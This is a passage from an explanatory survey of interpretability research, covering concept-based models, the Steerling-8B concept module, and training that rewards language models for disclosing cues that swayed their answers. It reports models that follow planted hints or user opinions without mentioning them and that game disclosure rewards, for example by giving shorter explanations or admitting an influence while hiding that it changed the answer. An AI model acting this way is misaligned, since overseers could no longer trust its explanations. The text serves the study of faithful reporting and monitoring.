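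Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, also want to keep useful leakage. But in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, they prove that his two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, are not enough to make corrections safe. Correcting the concepts can increase the error by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly.

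For example, suppose a model often fails to detect the yellow wings of goldfinches photographed in the shade, and an unnamed unit responds to shade. The label predictor may learn that "no yellow wings" together with shade means a goldfinch. If a person then corrects the concept to "yellow wings", the predictor receives a combination that was rare in training, and a correct answer may become wrong.

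L_int trains only for the case in which somebody corrects every concept, but a person checking a long list will usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each correction that makes matters worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

Suppose a person corrects two concepts, and the loss goes from 0.50 to 0.58 after the first correction, then to 0.40 after the second. The final result is better, but the first correction did harm. L_int depends only on the final loss of 0.40, while L_mono penalises the rise of 0.08.

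They trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int alone, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding L_mono lowered this to 51% and cut the average size of the largest rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more of the information needed to identify the species, which is also when leakage can help a model most.

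## A language model built to attribute its words to concepts

Koh and colleagues' image classifiers used at most 112 named concepts. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any text it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, published a technical report in August.

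Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steerling-8B is instead trained to fill in text where some tokens have been replaced with a mask symbol. To write, it takes a block of 64 masks and fills them in one by one, starting with the token it is most confident about.

### Where the concept names come from

People could not label the concepts in more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, and had the language model name the rest and merge near-duplicates. A smaller model then applied the final list of labels to about 11 billion passages.

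To check the names, the researchers showed people only the words most typical of a concept. In 55% of responses, people recognised a concept in the words, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The automatic names therefore usually describe the labelled text well, but this study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it is not evidence of how that model uses the concepts.

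### Splitting the hidden state

For each position in the text, the model's 32 layers produce a hidden state, h, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the token and its context. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a set of output weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before this last step, which works as follows:

1. A small network reads h and gives each named concept i an activation k_i between 0 and 1.
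2. Each named concept also has a learned vector K_i, with as many numbers as h. The module multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results: k̂ = Σ k_i K_i.
3. It does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels: û = Σ u_j U_j.
4. It calculates what is left over, the residual: ε = h − k̂ − û.
5. It adds the three parts together and passes the sum to the output weights.

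If W_y is the list of output weights for token y, the token's score is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Each score is therefore the exact sum of what the concepts and the residual contribute, and named concept i contributes k_i(K_i·W_y). In later training, the module keeps only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so each score has at most 160 concepts to inspect.

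People can sometimes work out afterwards what an unknown concept detects. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling and broken Unicode characters.

### What an exact sum does and does not buy

Suppose the token "goal" gets a score of 8.0, of which 3.0 comes from named concepts, 4.5 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the residual. These parts add up exactly to the score, but the named concepts account for only three eighths of it.

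Exact attribution makes the effects of some edits predictable. If the concept "football" contributes 2.0 to a score of 8.0, setting its activation to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score to exactly 6.0.

But the split alone places no constraint on how the model works, because the three parts always add back to the original hidden state:

k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

This identity, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, holds whatever the concept vectors are. If we replaced the named concepts' vectors with random numbers, the residual would change to make up the difference. The token "goal" would still score 8.0, perhaps with −1.0 from named concepts, 4.5 from unknown ones and 4.5 from the residual. The finished model would write the same text even if we deleted the module.

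An edit works only if the residual keeps its old value. If the module recalculated the residual after somebody switched off "football", the residual's contribution would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 and the score would return to 8.0, which would undo the edit.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This is an overstatement, since the whole hidden state still reaches the output. If the concepts do reflect how the model chooses its words, that is because of how the researchers trained the model.

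### The training terms

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

| Loss | What it asks for | Failure it is meant to prevent | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Correct predictions of the masked tokens | Poor text | The whole model, except the unknown-concept part |
| Concept | High activations for the concepts that label a passage, low ones for the rest | Activations that have nothing to do with the concepts' names | The named-concept part and the layers before it |
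| Reconstruction | Unknown concepts that reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts | A residual that carries most of the prediction | The unknown-concept part only |
| Independence | No linear relationship between the named and unknown parts | Unknown concepts that repeat what the named ones contain | The unknown-concept part only |

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole passage, although only some of its words may express the concept. The module therefore combines the activations at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

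1 − Π_t (1 − k_c,t)

Here k_c,t is the activation of concept c at token t, and Π is the product over the masked tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One strong activation is enough to make the loss low.

The last column of the table helps to distinguish a change in the display from a change in the computation. During pretraining, the main stage of training, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown-concept part. They improve the module's description of h but don't directly change how the earlier layers produce it. The concept loss does update those layers, and it encourages them to encode the labels. But as with a probe, finding a concept in h does not show that the model uses it to choose the next word.

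Residual dropout pushes the model more directly to use its concepts. It randomly removes the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in a shorter stage called mid-training. Without the residual, "goal" would score 7.5 in the earlier example, so training favours hidden states that the concepts can reproduce. However, the unknown concepts can reproduce these states as well as the named ones can.

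The researchers also use teacher forcing, which sometimes replaces the predicted activations of the named concepts with the true labels before the output step. This protects the model from unreliable predictions early in training and is meant to prevent concept leakage. The unknown concepts have no true labels, so the researchers substitute h minus the labelled concepts' contribution. The rate of teacher forcing for named concepts starts at 100%, falls to 50% during pretraining and reaches zero by the end of mid-training, because a model in use has no labels.

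Madsen and colleagues tested some of these choices on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Reducing teacher forcing to zero during pretraining, instead of stopping at 50%, hardly affected the model's language ability. But the named concepts' vectors matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 when teacher forcing stopped at 50%.

Removing the residual altogether did affect behaviour. The model then had to predict every token from its concepts alone, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing would give 25%. Steerling-8B keeps the residual because of this drop in accuracy. The experiment suggests that the residual carries information the model needs, although Guide Labs calls it a "small correction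 term" on its software page.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into two parts. An attribution has causal faithfulness if it meets three conditions:

- **Nativeness:** its variables belong to the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** its scores correctly predict what happens when somebody edits those variables.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for that kind of edit.

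Semantic faithfulness adds two conditions about meaning:

- **Interpretation:** the human description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for a large enough share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the remainder.

Concept leakage violates the interpretation condition. In the researchers' example, a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender. Its score can correctly predict the effect of an edit even though its name describes only part of the information it carries.

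Editing a concept can reveal such hidden content. Steerling-8B's vector for academic and commercial publishing raises the scores of publishing words but also lowers those of some unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted the concept to suppress it, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions.

For edits inside the module, agreement follows from arithmetic and would hold even with random vectors. Nativeness is also weaker than it sounds, because the residual lets us write h as a sum that includes any vectors we choose. Most of the evidence that the named concepts explain the model's words must therefore come from tests of semantic faithfulness. The unknown concepts cannot meet the interpretation condition until someone describes them.

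The module also explains only the last step. It may show that "football" was active, but not how the 32 preceding layers produced that activation. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. They also offer integrated gradients to score the tokens in the prompt. The mask symbol is a sensible reference because the model learned in training to treat it as missing information. These scores indicate which words mattered, but not what the layers did with them.

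### What the four metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability after pretraining, after mid-training, and after a final stage that taught the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Share of output from named and unknown concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
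| Dependence between named and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between concept vectors and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The model's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it recognises the concepts, because the loss averages over 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. Suppose eight labels apply to each passage, about the average number the labelling model assigned in the researchers' checks. A rule that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022.

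For the share of output from concepts, the researchers compare the sizes of the three contributions:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the "goal" example the measure is 7.5/8.0, or 94%, although named concepts supply only 37.5% of the score. If they supplied 0.5 and the unknown concepts 7.0, the result would still be 94%. Contributions can also cancel out. With 20 from named concepts, −20 from unknown ones and 8 from the residual, the measure would be 83%, yet the concepts together would add nothing to the score. The reported 87.6% after mid-training therefore shows that the residual is fairly small, but does not show how much the named concepts contribute.

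The dependence measure detects only linear relationships. Its value worsened during instruction training, meaning that the named and unknown parts overlapped more. This overlap makes it harder to attribute a word to one part or the other.

For the last measure, the researchers took the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. Pretraining didn't directly reward such a match, so the rating of 3.73 is reasonably good evidence that the named vectors acquired appropriate meanings. The later ratings are less independent of training, because mid-training rewarded concepts for producing their typical words. A vector with the right meaning could also have little effect on the model's ordinary predictions.

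### What the module costs

To find out whether the module makes models worse, Madsen and colleagues trained dozens of smaller models with and without it. They fitted the lowest loss achieved at each compute budget C with the formula

L = a·C^α

For models that fill in masks, α was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it, so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11.5% without the module and 15.3% with it. For left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. The researchers conclude that interpretability carries a small penalty that stays fixed with scale.

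The faster improvement is partly an artefact, as the researchers point out. The concept module made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4% in Steerling-8B, which put the small models at a disadvantage that larger ones don't have. The difference in α also doesn't amount to a fixed loss in performance, because the gap between the two curves changes with compute. The compute budgets for the small concept models spanned only about a 30-fold range, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of them. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. The loss was therefore predictable, but measuring how much the module raises it at that size would require an otherwise identical model without the module.

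The four interpretability measures also improved with compute. However, the predicted dependence between Steerling-8B's named and unknown parts varied greatly with the formula. A formula based on compute alone gave 2.16, so the measured 1.55 looked better than expected. A formula that used model size and training data separately, and fitted the small models more closely, gave 0.62, so 1.55 looked much worse than expected.

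After mid-training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, averaging 57.8%, but their developers had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but it does not isolate the module's effect because the models also differed in training data and methods.

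### Steering the model towards a concept

If a concept's vector affects what the model writes, adding more of it should make the text more about that concept. To test this, Madsen and colleagues took 72 randomly chosen concepts and added each one's vector to the hidden state in the layers before the module. A language model gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either is low.

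| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering the pretrained model brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt, but produced worse writing. For about a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added the concept's vector to the hidden state. Each concept has separate weights for detecting it and for influencing the output, and these were poorly connected for those concepts. The module could therefore show a concept as absent while someone was steering the model toward it.

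Mid-training included four short phases to correct this. The researchers added a concept's vector at tokens that expressed the concept, then rewarded the model for a high activation and for giving more probability to the concept's typical words. In a smaller comparison, adding these phases raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, but raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14. Scores on general language tests hardly changed.

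The ratings of the steered text are evidence of changed behaviour because they depend on what the model writes, not on the activations it displays. The higher activations are weaker evidence because training rewarded them directly. Even successful steering shows only how the model responds when somebody adds a concept's vector, not how much the model relies on that vector when nobody intervenes. Steering the mid-trained model also didn't score clearly higher than describing the concept in the prompt, which had already scored 1.16 with the pretrained model.

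### Tests by outsiders

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that the concept loss might make the model appear interpretable without the named concepts affecting its decisions. One way to test this would be to train a second model on shuffled concept labels, a placebo like the random hints for image models. Outsiders cannot easily do this because Guide Labs released the software for running the model but not the training code. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), outside researchers redrew the model's operations as a diagram but did not test its behaviour.

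Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing the named concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a medical hazard, and searched its replies for words that indicated an urgent response. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and changed their activations. The table shows the results for the 132 hazards in cases written by a physician. The unedited model had detected 47 of these and missed 85.

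| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 20% | 53% |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from successful cases | 22% | 51% |
| Random concepts set to zero | 31% | 62% |

Editing the hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones, and every edit did more harm than good. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the model's computation, citing the fact that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But with 33,732 concepts, this leaves an average of 27 above that level, close to the 32 the module is designed to use. Their finding that the hazard concepts were hardly more active in detected cases than in missed ones is better evidence that these concepts played little part in the task.

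The experiment was also a poor test of control because the unedited model could hardly do the task, flagging 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. The researchers also appear to have let the model choose its words partly at random here, so some replies would have changed without any edit. If each new reply had a 36% chance of flagging a hazard, whatever the first reply was, rerunning the model would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. The results for random concepts are close to that. A fairer test of whether the model's named concepts affect its decisions would make the same edits on a task the model does well and compare the results with repeated unedited runs.

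## Rewarding language models for saying what swayed them

Steerling-8B has a built-in module that attributes the model's words to concepts. Most language models lack one, so their users have to rely on the models' own explanations, which often leave out what influenced the answer. If a prompt contains the line "My teacher believes the answer is A", a model may switch its answer to A and then defend A without mentioning the teacher.

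Researchers have begun to reward models for mentioning such influences. The developer in the X-ray example wanted the classifier to stop using the shortcut, but these researchers want the model to report the shortcut, whether or not it keeps using it. A change in reporting alone would therefore be a success. But training can also change the model's answers, so the model can score better on a test of honesty without reporting its influences any better than before.

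### Mentioning an insertion only if it mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about eight billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They gave each model each question with and without inserted text. Some insertions were single words placed where the grammar allowed, such as "secretly" before a verb. Others were opinions that favoured a wrong answer and were attributed to the user, a teacher, a colleague or someone else.

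If the model's two answers differ, the insertion influenced the answer. The model then explains the answer it gave with the insertion present, and a program checks whether the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is 1 in two of the four possible cases:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion did not change the answer | 0 | 1 |

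Penalising false admissions keeps the model from mentioning every insertion. Cheah and colleagues also balanced the data so that half of the insertions had changed the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore gets an average reward of 0.5.

To measure the result over a whole dataset, they used the phi correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

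Here a to d are the numbers of prompts in the four cases in the table above, from left to right and top to bottom. The result is 1 if the model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answers, and 0 if its mentions are unrelated to whether an insertion changed its answer.

Suppose we test a model on 200 prompts, each with an inserted opinion. The table shows invented results before training and after two kinds of change.

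| | Before | Better reporting | Harder to sway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed, mentions the opinion (a) | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Swayed, does not mention it (b) | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Not swayed, mentions it (c) | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Not swayed, does not mention it (d) | 95 | 85 | 175 |
| Average reward | 0.525 | 0.825 | 0.925 |
| φ | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Before training, φ is (10 × 95 − 90 × 5)/√(100 × 100 × 15 × 185), or 0.09. Better reporting raises it to 0.65. The model in the last column mentions the opinion in the same 15 explanations as before, but resists it in 80 cases where it used to follow it without saying so. Its φ rises to 0.54, and its average reward is higher than that of the model that learned to report. A model could also earn the full reward by following every opinion and always saying so.

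The number of swayed answers shows which change took place, which the reward and φ cannot do. It stays at 100 if the model gets better at reporting what swayed it and falls to 20 if the model becomes harder to sway.

Cheah and colleagues' training did not directly reward the model for becoming harder to sway. Before training, they recorded which insertions changed the model's answers, and they kept those labels throughout. They applied the reward only to the words of the explanation, which the model wrote with its answer already in the prompt. But the answers can still shift, because they depend on the same weights as the explanations. If the model stops following the teacher, it is still rewarded for mentioning the teacher, because the label hasn't changed.

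### Predicting an influence and disclosing it

Before using rewards, Cheah and colleagues tried supervised training, teaching the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion changed their answer. On new questions from the training datasets, the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the actual influence reached 0.55 for inserted words and 0.59 for opinions. On two unseen datasets, it was only 0.12 and 0.13.

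When the researchers asked these models to explain their answers, the models still did not mention the influences. Their training had rewarded a one-word prediction and had not involved explanations. A model may also learn to predict influence by recognising the kinds of question on which it tends to waver, without learning anything about how it reached a particular answer.

Rewarding the explanations worked better. The table gives φ for models trained and tested on the same kind of insertion.

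| Insertion | Model | Test questions, before | Test questions, after | Unseen datasets, before | Unseen datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Word | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The high figure for unseen datasets, 0.691, comes from one model and one kind of insertion. Opinions follow a small set of templates, which may make them easy to recognise in a new dataset. With inserted words, neither model reached 0.1 on the unseen datasets.

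Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The largest gain on the test questions was Llama's, from 0.048 to 0.178. Cheah and colleagues describe this as the result of training on words and testing on opinions, and suggest that the model had partly learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. But their results table lists it under training on opinions and testing on words. For the case they describe, the table shows a rise only from 0.038 to 0.057.

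An explanation can also mention an influence without disclosing that it changed the answer. In one example, Qwen had to decide whether a cyclist riding down a road was fixing his bike. It answered "No" on its own, but "Maybe" when the prompt said that a colleague thought the answer was "Maybe". Before training, it justified "Maybe" by saying that the text gave no information about repairs. After training on opinions, it gave the same justification and added that the colleague's answer was correct. This earned the reward, but a reader would conclude that the model had independently agreed with the colleague.

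Inserting a word raises a different problem, because it can change the correct answer. A picture of two workers and some bystanders supports "There are several people" but not "There are several educated people". A model that changes its answer here is right to do so, and its explanation should mention the inserted word as it would any other relevant evidence.

Cheah and colleagues also checked for two ways of gaming the reward. Copying from the prompt would have produced mentions automatically, but they found no significant increase in it. Explanations did become shorter, particularly when they did not mention the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident, but it may also omit context that a human overseer needs.

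The paper does not report how often insertions swayed the models after training, so nobody knows whether training made them easier or harder to sway. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither the drift in the answers nor the change in accuracy. They also describe the final test in two ways, as a comparison with the trained model's current answers and as a comparison with the original model's. If the test used the current answers, part of the gain could come from answers drifting towards the old labels. If it used the original answers, φ measures how well the trained model describes its untrained predecessor. Either way, the training clearly changed the explanations.

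### Reasoning that helps another model predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do in a different case. The reader is a second language model, called the simulator. In the first set of experiments, the model answers a question with two options and a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion or a fake comment marking one option as correct. The training then works as follows:

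1. The researchers run the model on the question with the cue and without it.
2. The simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer the model gives without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
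4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

To measure success, Hase and Potts treat the simulator as a monitor that should detect when a cue has changed an answer:

G = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of swayed answers that the monitor detects. The false alarm rate is the share of unswayed answers that it wrongly flags. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

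On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised this score by about 35 percentage points. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Describing the test to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in its instructions raised its score by only 11 points, compared with 36 after training.

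In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before this training, gpt-oss-120b answers "No" on the grounds that the offence is minor. After training, it reasons that taking the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "Yes", then writes that it will adjust its response to her view and answers "No". The model still defers to her, but a reader can now see this in its reasoning.

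Hase and Potts accept this outcome, since their reward does not specify what evidence a model should use. But the training may have changed how the model reaches its answer. Cheah and colleagues' models explained an answer they had already given, whereas Hase and Potts's models reason first, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Writing that it will defer to the user makes the model more likely to answer "No."

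### Checking whether the answers moved

Hase and Potts compare the simulator with a second one that gets the question and the answer but not the reasoning. With planted cues, the second simulator's score stayed about the same during training, which they take as evidence that the gains came from the reasoning. However, this simulator rarely predicts that a cue changed an answer, so its score might stay flat even if the model became easier or harder to sway.

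A more direct check is the share of answers that cues change. Hase and Potts report that this share stayed roughly constant in sufficiently large models, but they chose the size of the reward partly to keep it constant. They give an extra weight of 5 to examples in which the reasoning corrects a prediction that would have been wrong if based on the answer alone. Such examples arise mostly when a cue has changed the answer. Training reinforces the final answer along with the reasoning, so rewarding these examples encourages the model to follow cues as well as to admit their influence.

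They found that a weight above 5 can make cues sway the model more often, while a lower weight can make cues sway it less often and still improve the monitor's accuracy. To keep the answers steady, they also trained the model on many of its own responses to questions without cues. Because they tracked how often the answers changed, their result is stronger evidence of better reporting than Cheah and colleagues'. It also confirms that a reward for disclosure can alter the behaviour the model is supposed to disclose.

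For the second set of experiments, a language model wrote a related question for each original one, with no planted cue. In one original question, a parent says they stopped taking their son on summer camping trips because he can swim. The model being trained has to judge whether this is justified. In the related question, the reason is that he can't swim. The model answers "No" to both. Before training, the model wrote only that being able to swim would not prevent camping in its reasoning on the first question, and the simulator wrongly predicted "Yes" for the second. After training, the model added that a child does not need to swim to camp, and the simulator correctly predicted "No".

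These gains were much smaller, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, and some of that came from the model's answers rather than its reasoning. Suppose a simulator is right 78% of the time with the reasoning and 76% without it. If training raises these figures to 80% and 78%, the reasoning still adds only 2 points, and the improvement comes from the model becoming easier to predict from its answers.

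Something similar happened on ETHICS-commonsense, a dataset on everyday ethics, and MMLU-Pro-Law, a dataset on law. The simulator without access to the reasoning improved too, so Hase and Potts attribute these gains to more consistent answers. The reasoning did become more useful on SNLI, where its contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on a dataset about justice, where it rose from 1.5 to 3.0. Predictions did not improve on MMLU.

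More consistent answers may be welcome, but they are a real effect of a reward intended for explanations. The second simulator is a control here, much as the random hints were in visual question answering.

### How far the habit of disclosure spreads

With planted cues, the improvement carried over to six kinds of cue the model had not seen in training. It also carried over to new subjects when the researchers trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on MMLU and tested it on school science, everyday ethics and medical exam questions. On these tests, the monitor's score rose by 28 to 47 points.

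The improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained the large Qwen model on such cues, the monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions. They also found no transfer between training on planted cues and training on related questions.

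In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it could not see. It learned to discuss cues anyway, but had to guess which one. In its reasoning, it might describe how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer when the altered question contained a professor's opinion. They suggest that a similar difficulty may explain the small gains on related questions, which can differ from the originals in many ways.

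### Training a copy to describe the original

Predicting how one's answer would change is not the same as observing the computation behind it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning that they can learn to describe themselves better than other models can. They used three tasks:

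- **Describing features:** The describing model receives a direction in another model's activations, inserted into its input as if it were a word, and writes what kind of text activates it. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC", a good description is "city names".
- **Predicting internal edits:** The researchers run a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The describing model predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
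- **Predicting the effect of a hint:** A multiple-choice question includes a hint that names one of the options. The describing model predicts whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

In each task, the correct descriptions come from measurements on the model being described. For the feature task, an automated method finds the description that best predicts when the direction is active. For the other two tasks, the researchers make the edit and record the model's new answer.

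To test for privileged access, the researchers trained several models on the same descriptions of one model. If the questions alone contained all the information needed, another equally capable model should do as well as the one described. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct in the second and third tasks.

| Task | Model described | Copy of the same model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
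| Internal edits | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Internal edits | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Hint removed | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Hint removed | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The copy did better in every row. Without training, both models got less than 10% right. But the copy's advantage may not come from reading the activations. In the internal edits task, Li and colleagues also trained copies that did not receive the replacement activation. These got 59.9% right for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama, which is still better than the other model did with the activation.

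One possible reason is that a copy tends to answer questions as the original does. In the hint task, the copy could predict how the original would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas a different model would have to learn how the original tends to answer. This gives the copy an advantage in describing the original's behaviour, but it does not require the model to observe its own computation.

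The feature task depends more directly on the activations. A language model scored each description of Llama-3.1-8B's features out of 100 by comparing it with the reference description. Llama-3.1-8B's own copy scored 76, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, scored 77. The 70B model's score rose to 74 when the researchers trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

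Li and colleagues keep the original model fixed and fine-tune only the copy that describes it. They acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation, because fine-tuning changes the copy's outputs. For example, suppose the original model follows a hint, and the copy learns to state that removing the hint would change the answer. If fine-tuning has also made the copy ignore hints, its statement is true of the original but not of the copy.

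Developers could avoid this by using the original to answer questions and the copy to explain the answers. Nobody trains the original, so its behaviour cannot change, and any improvement in the explanations comes purely from better reporting. The drawback is that they would have to run two models. Developers who want one model to do both jobs would have to repeat the measurements on it after training, just as Cheah and colleagues would have to recompute which insertions sway their models.

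### Three styles of explanation

Training a model on one form of explanation could improve its explanations in general, or just teach it to produce that form. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, using three classification tasks: judging the sentiment of short social media posts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. They asked models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to explain their predictions in three styles: naming the most important word, blanking it out, or changing a word so that the prediction would flip.

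They built the training examples by blanking each word in turn:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

This is how much the probability of the model's prediction, ŷ, falls when word w is removed from text x. The word whose removal lowers the probability most becomes the target. For "I hate waking up early", the target might be "hate", so the model learns to name that word, to blank it out, or to replace it with "love".

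An explanation counts as faithful if making the edit flips the model's prediction. The test is strict because changing the most important word may not be enough to flip the prediction, so a low score does not mean that the model named the wrong word. In a sample of the sentiment training data for the larger model, removing the target word flipped only 30% of predictions.

The table shows what share of the larger model's one-word explanations were faithful on the sentiment task when Doi and colleagues trained and tested it on the same style.

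| Style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change a word to flip the prediction | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on the posts' correct labels without explanations had almost no effect on the first style and slightly lowered the other two, so the gains depended on the explanations and not just on more practice at the task.

The gains also carried over, to some extent, to styles and tasks not used in training. Models trained only to name important words became better at blanking them out and at changing the text to flip a prediction. Training a model to name words in social media posts also raised its scores on the other two tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 points. The model named words such as "hate" and "can't" in the posts but "Iraq" and "Google" in the news, so it was not just repeating a memorised list. Training in the other two styles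 did not reliably help with new tasks, and some comparisons between styles rest on fewer than 50 usable explanations.

This method, too, can change a model's predictions. On the news task, training the larger model to name important words reduced its classification accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7%, although Doi and colleagues say accuracy did not change significantly. A model with less stable predictions could score better on their test, because any edit would be more likely to flip the prediction. Comparing how often blanking random words flips predictions before and after training would show how much this affects the scores.

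Instability is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because in at least one case explanations improved without classification getting worse. When the researchers trained the same model to flip its prediction by changing a word, the share of faithful explanations rose from 4.9% to 41.7%, while its accuracy at classifying news stayed about the same, at 81.8%.

### Behaviour or approval as the target

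All four methods take their training targets from what the model does. The researchers change part of the input or an internal activation, observe the effect, and train the model to describe it. The hypothetical grader of X-ray reports described earlier instead rewarded any sentence that cited a finding in the lungs, whether or not the finding had affected the diagnosis.

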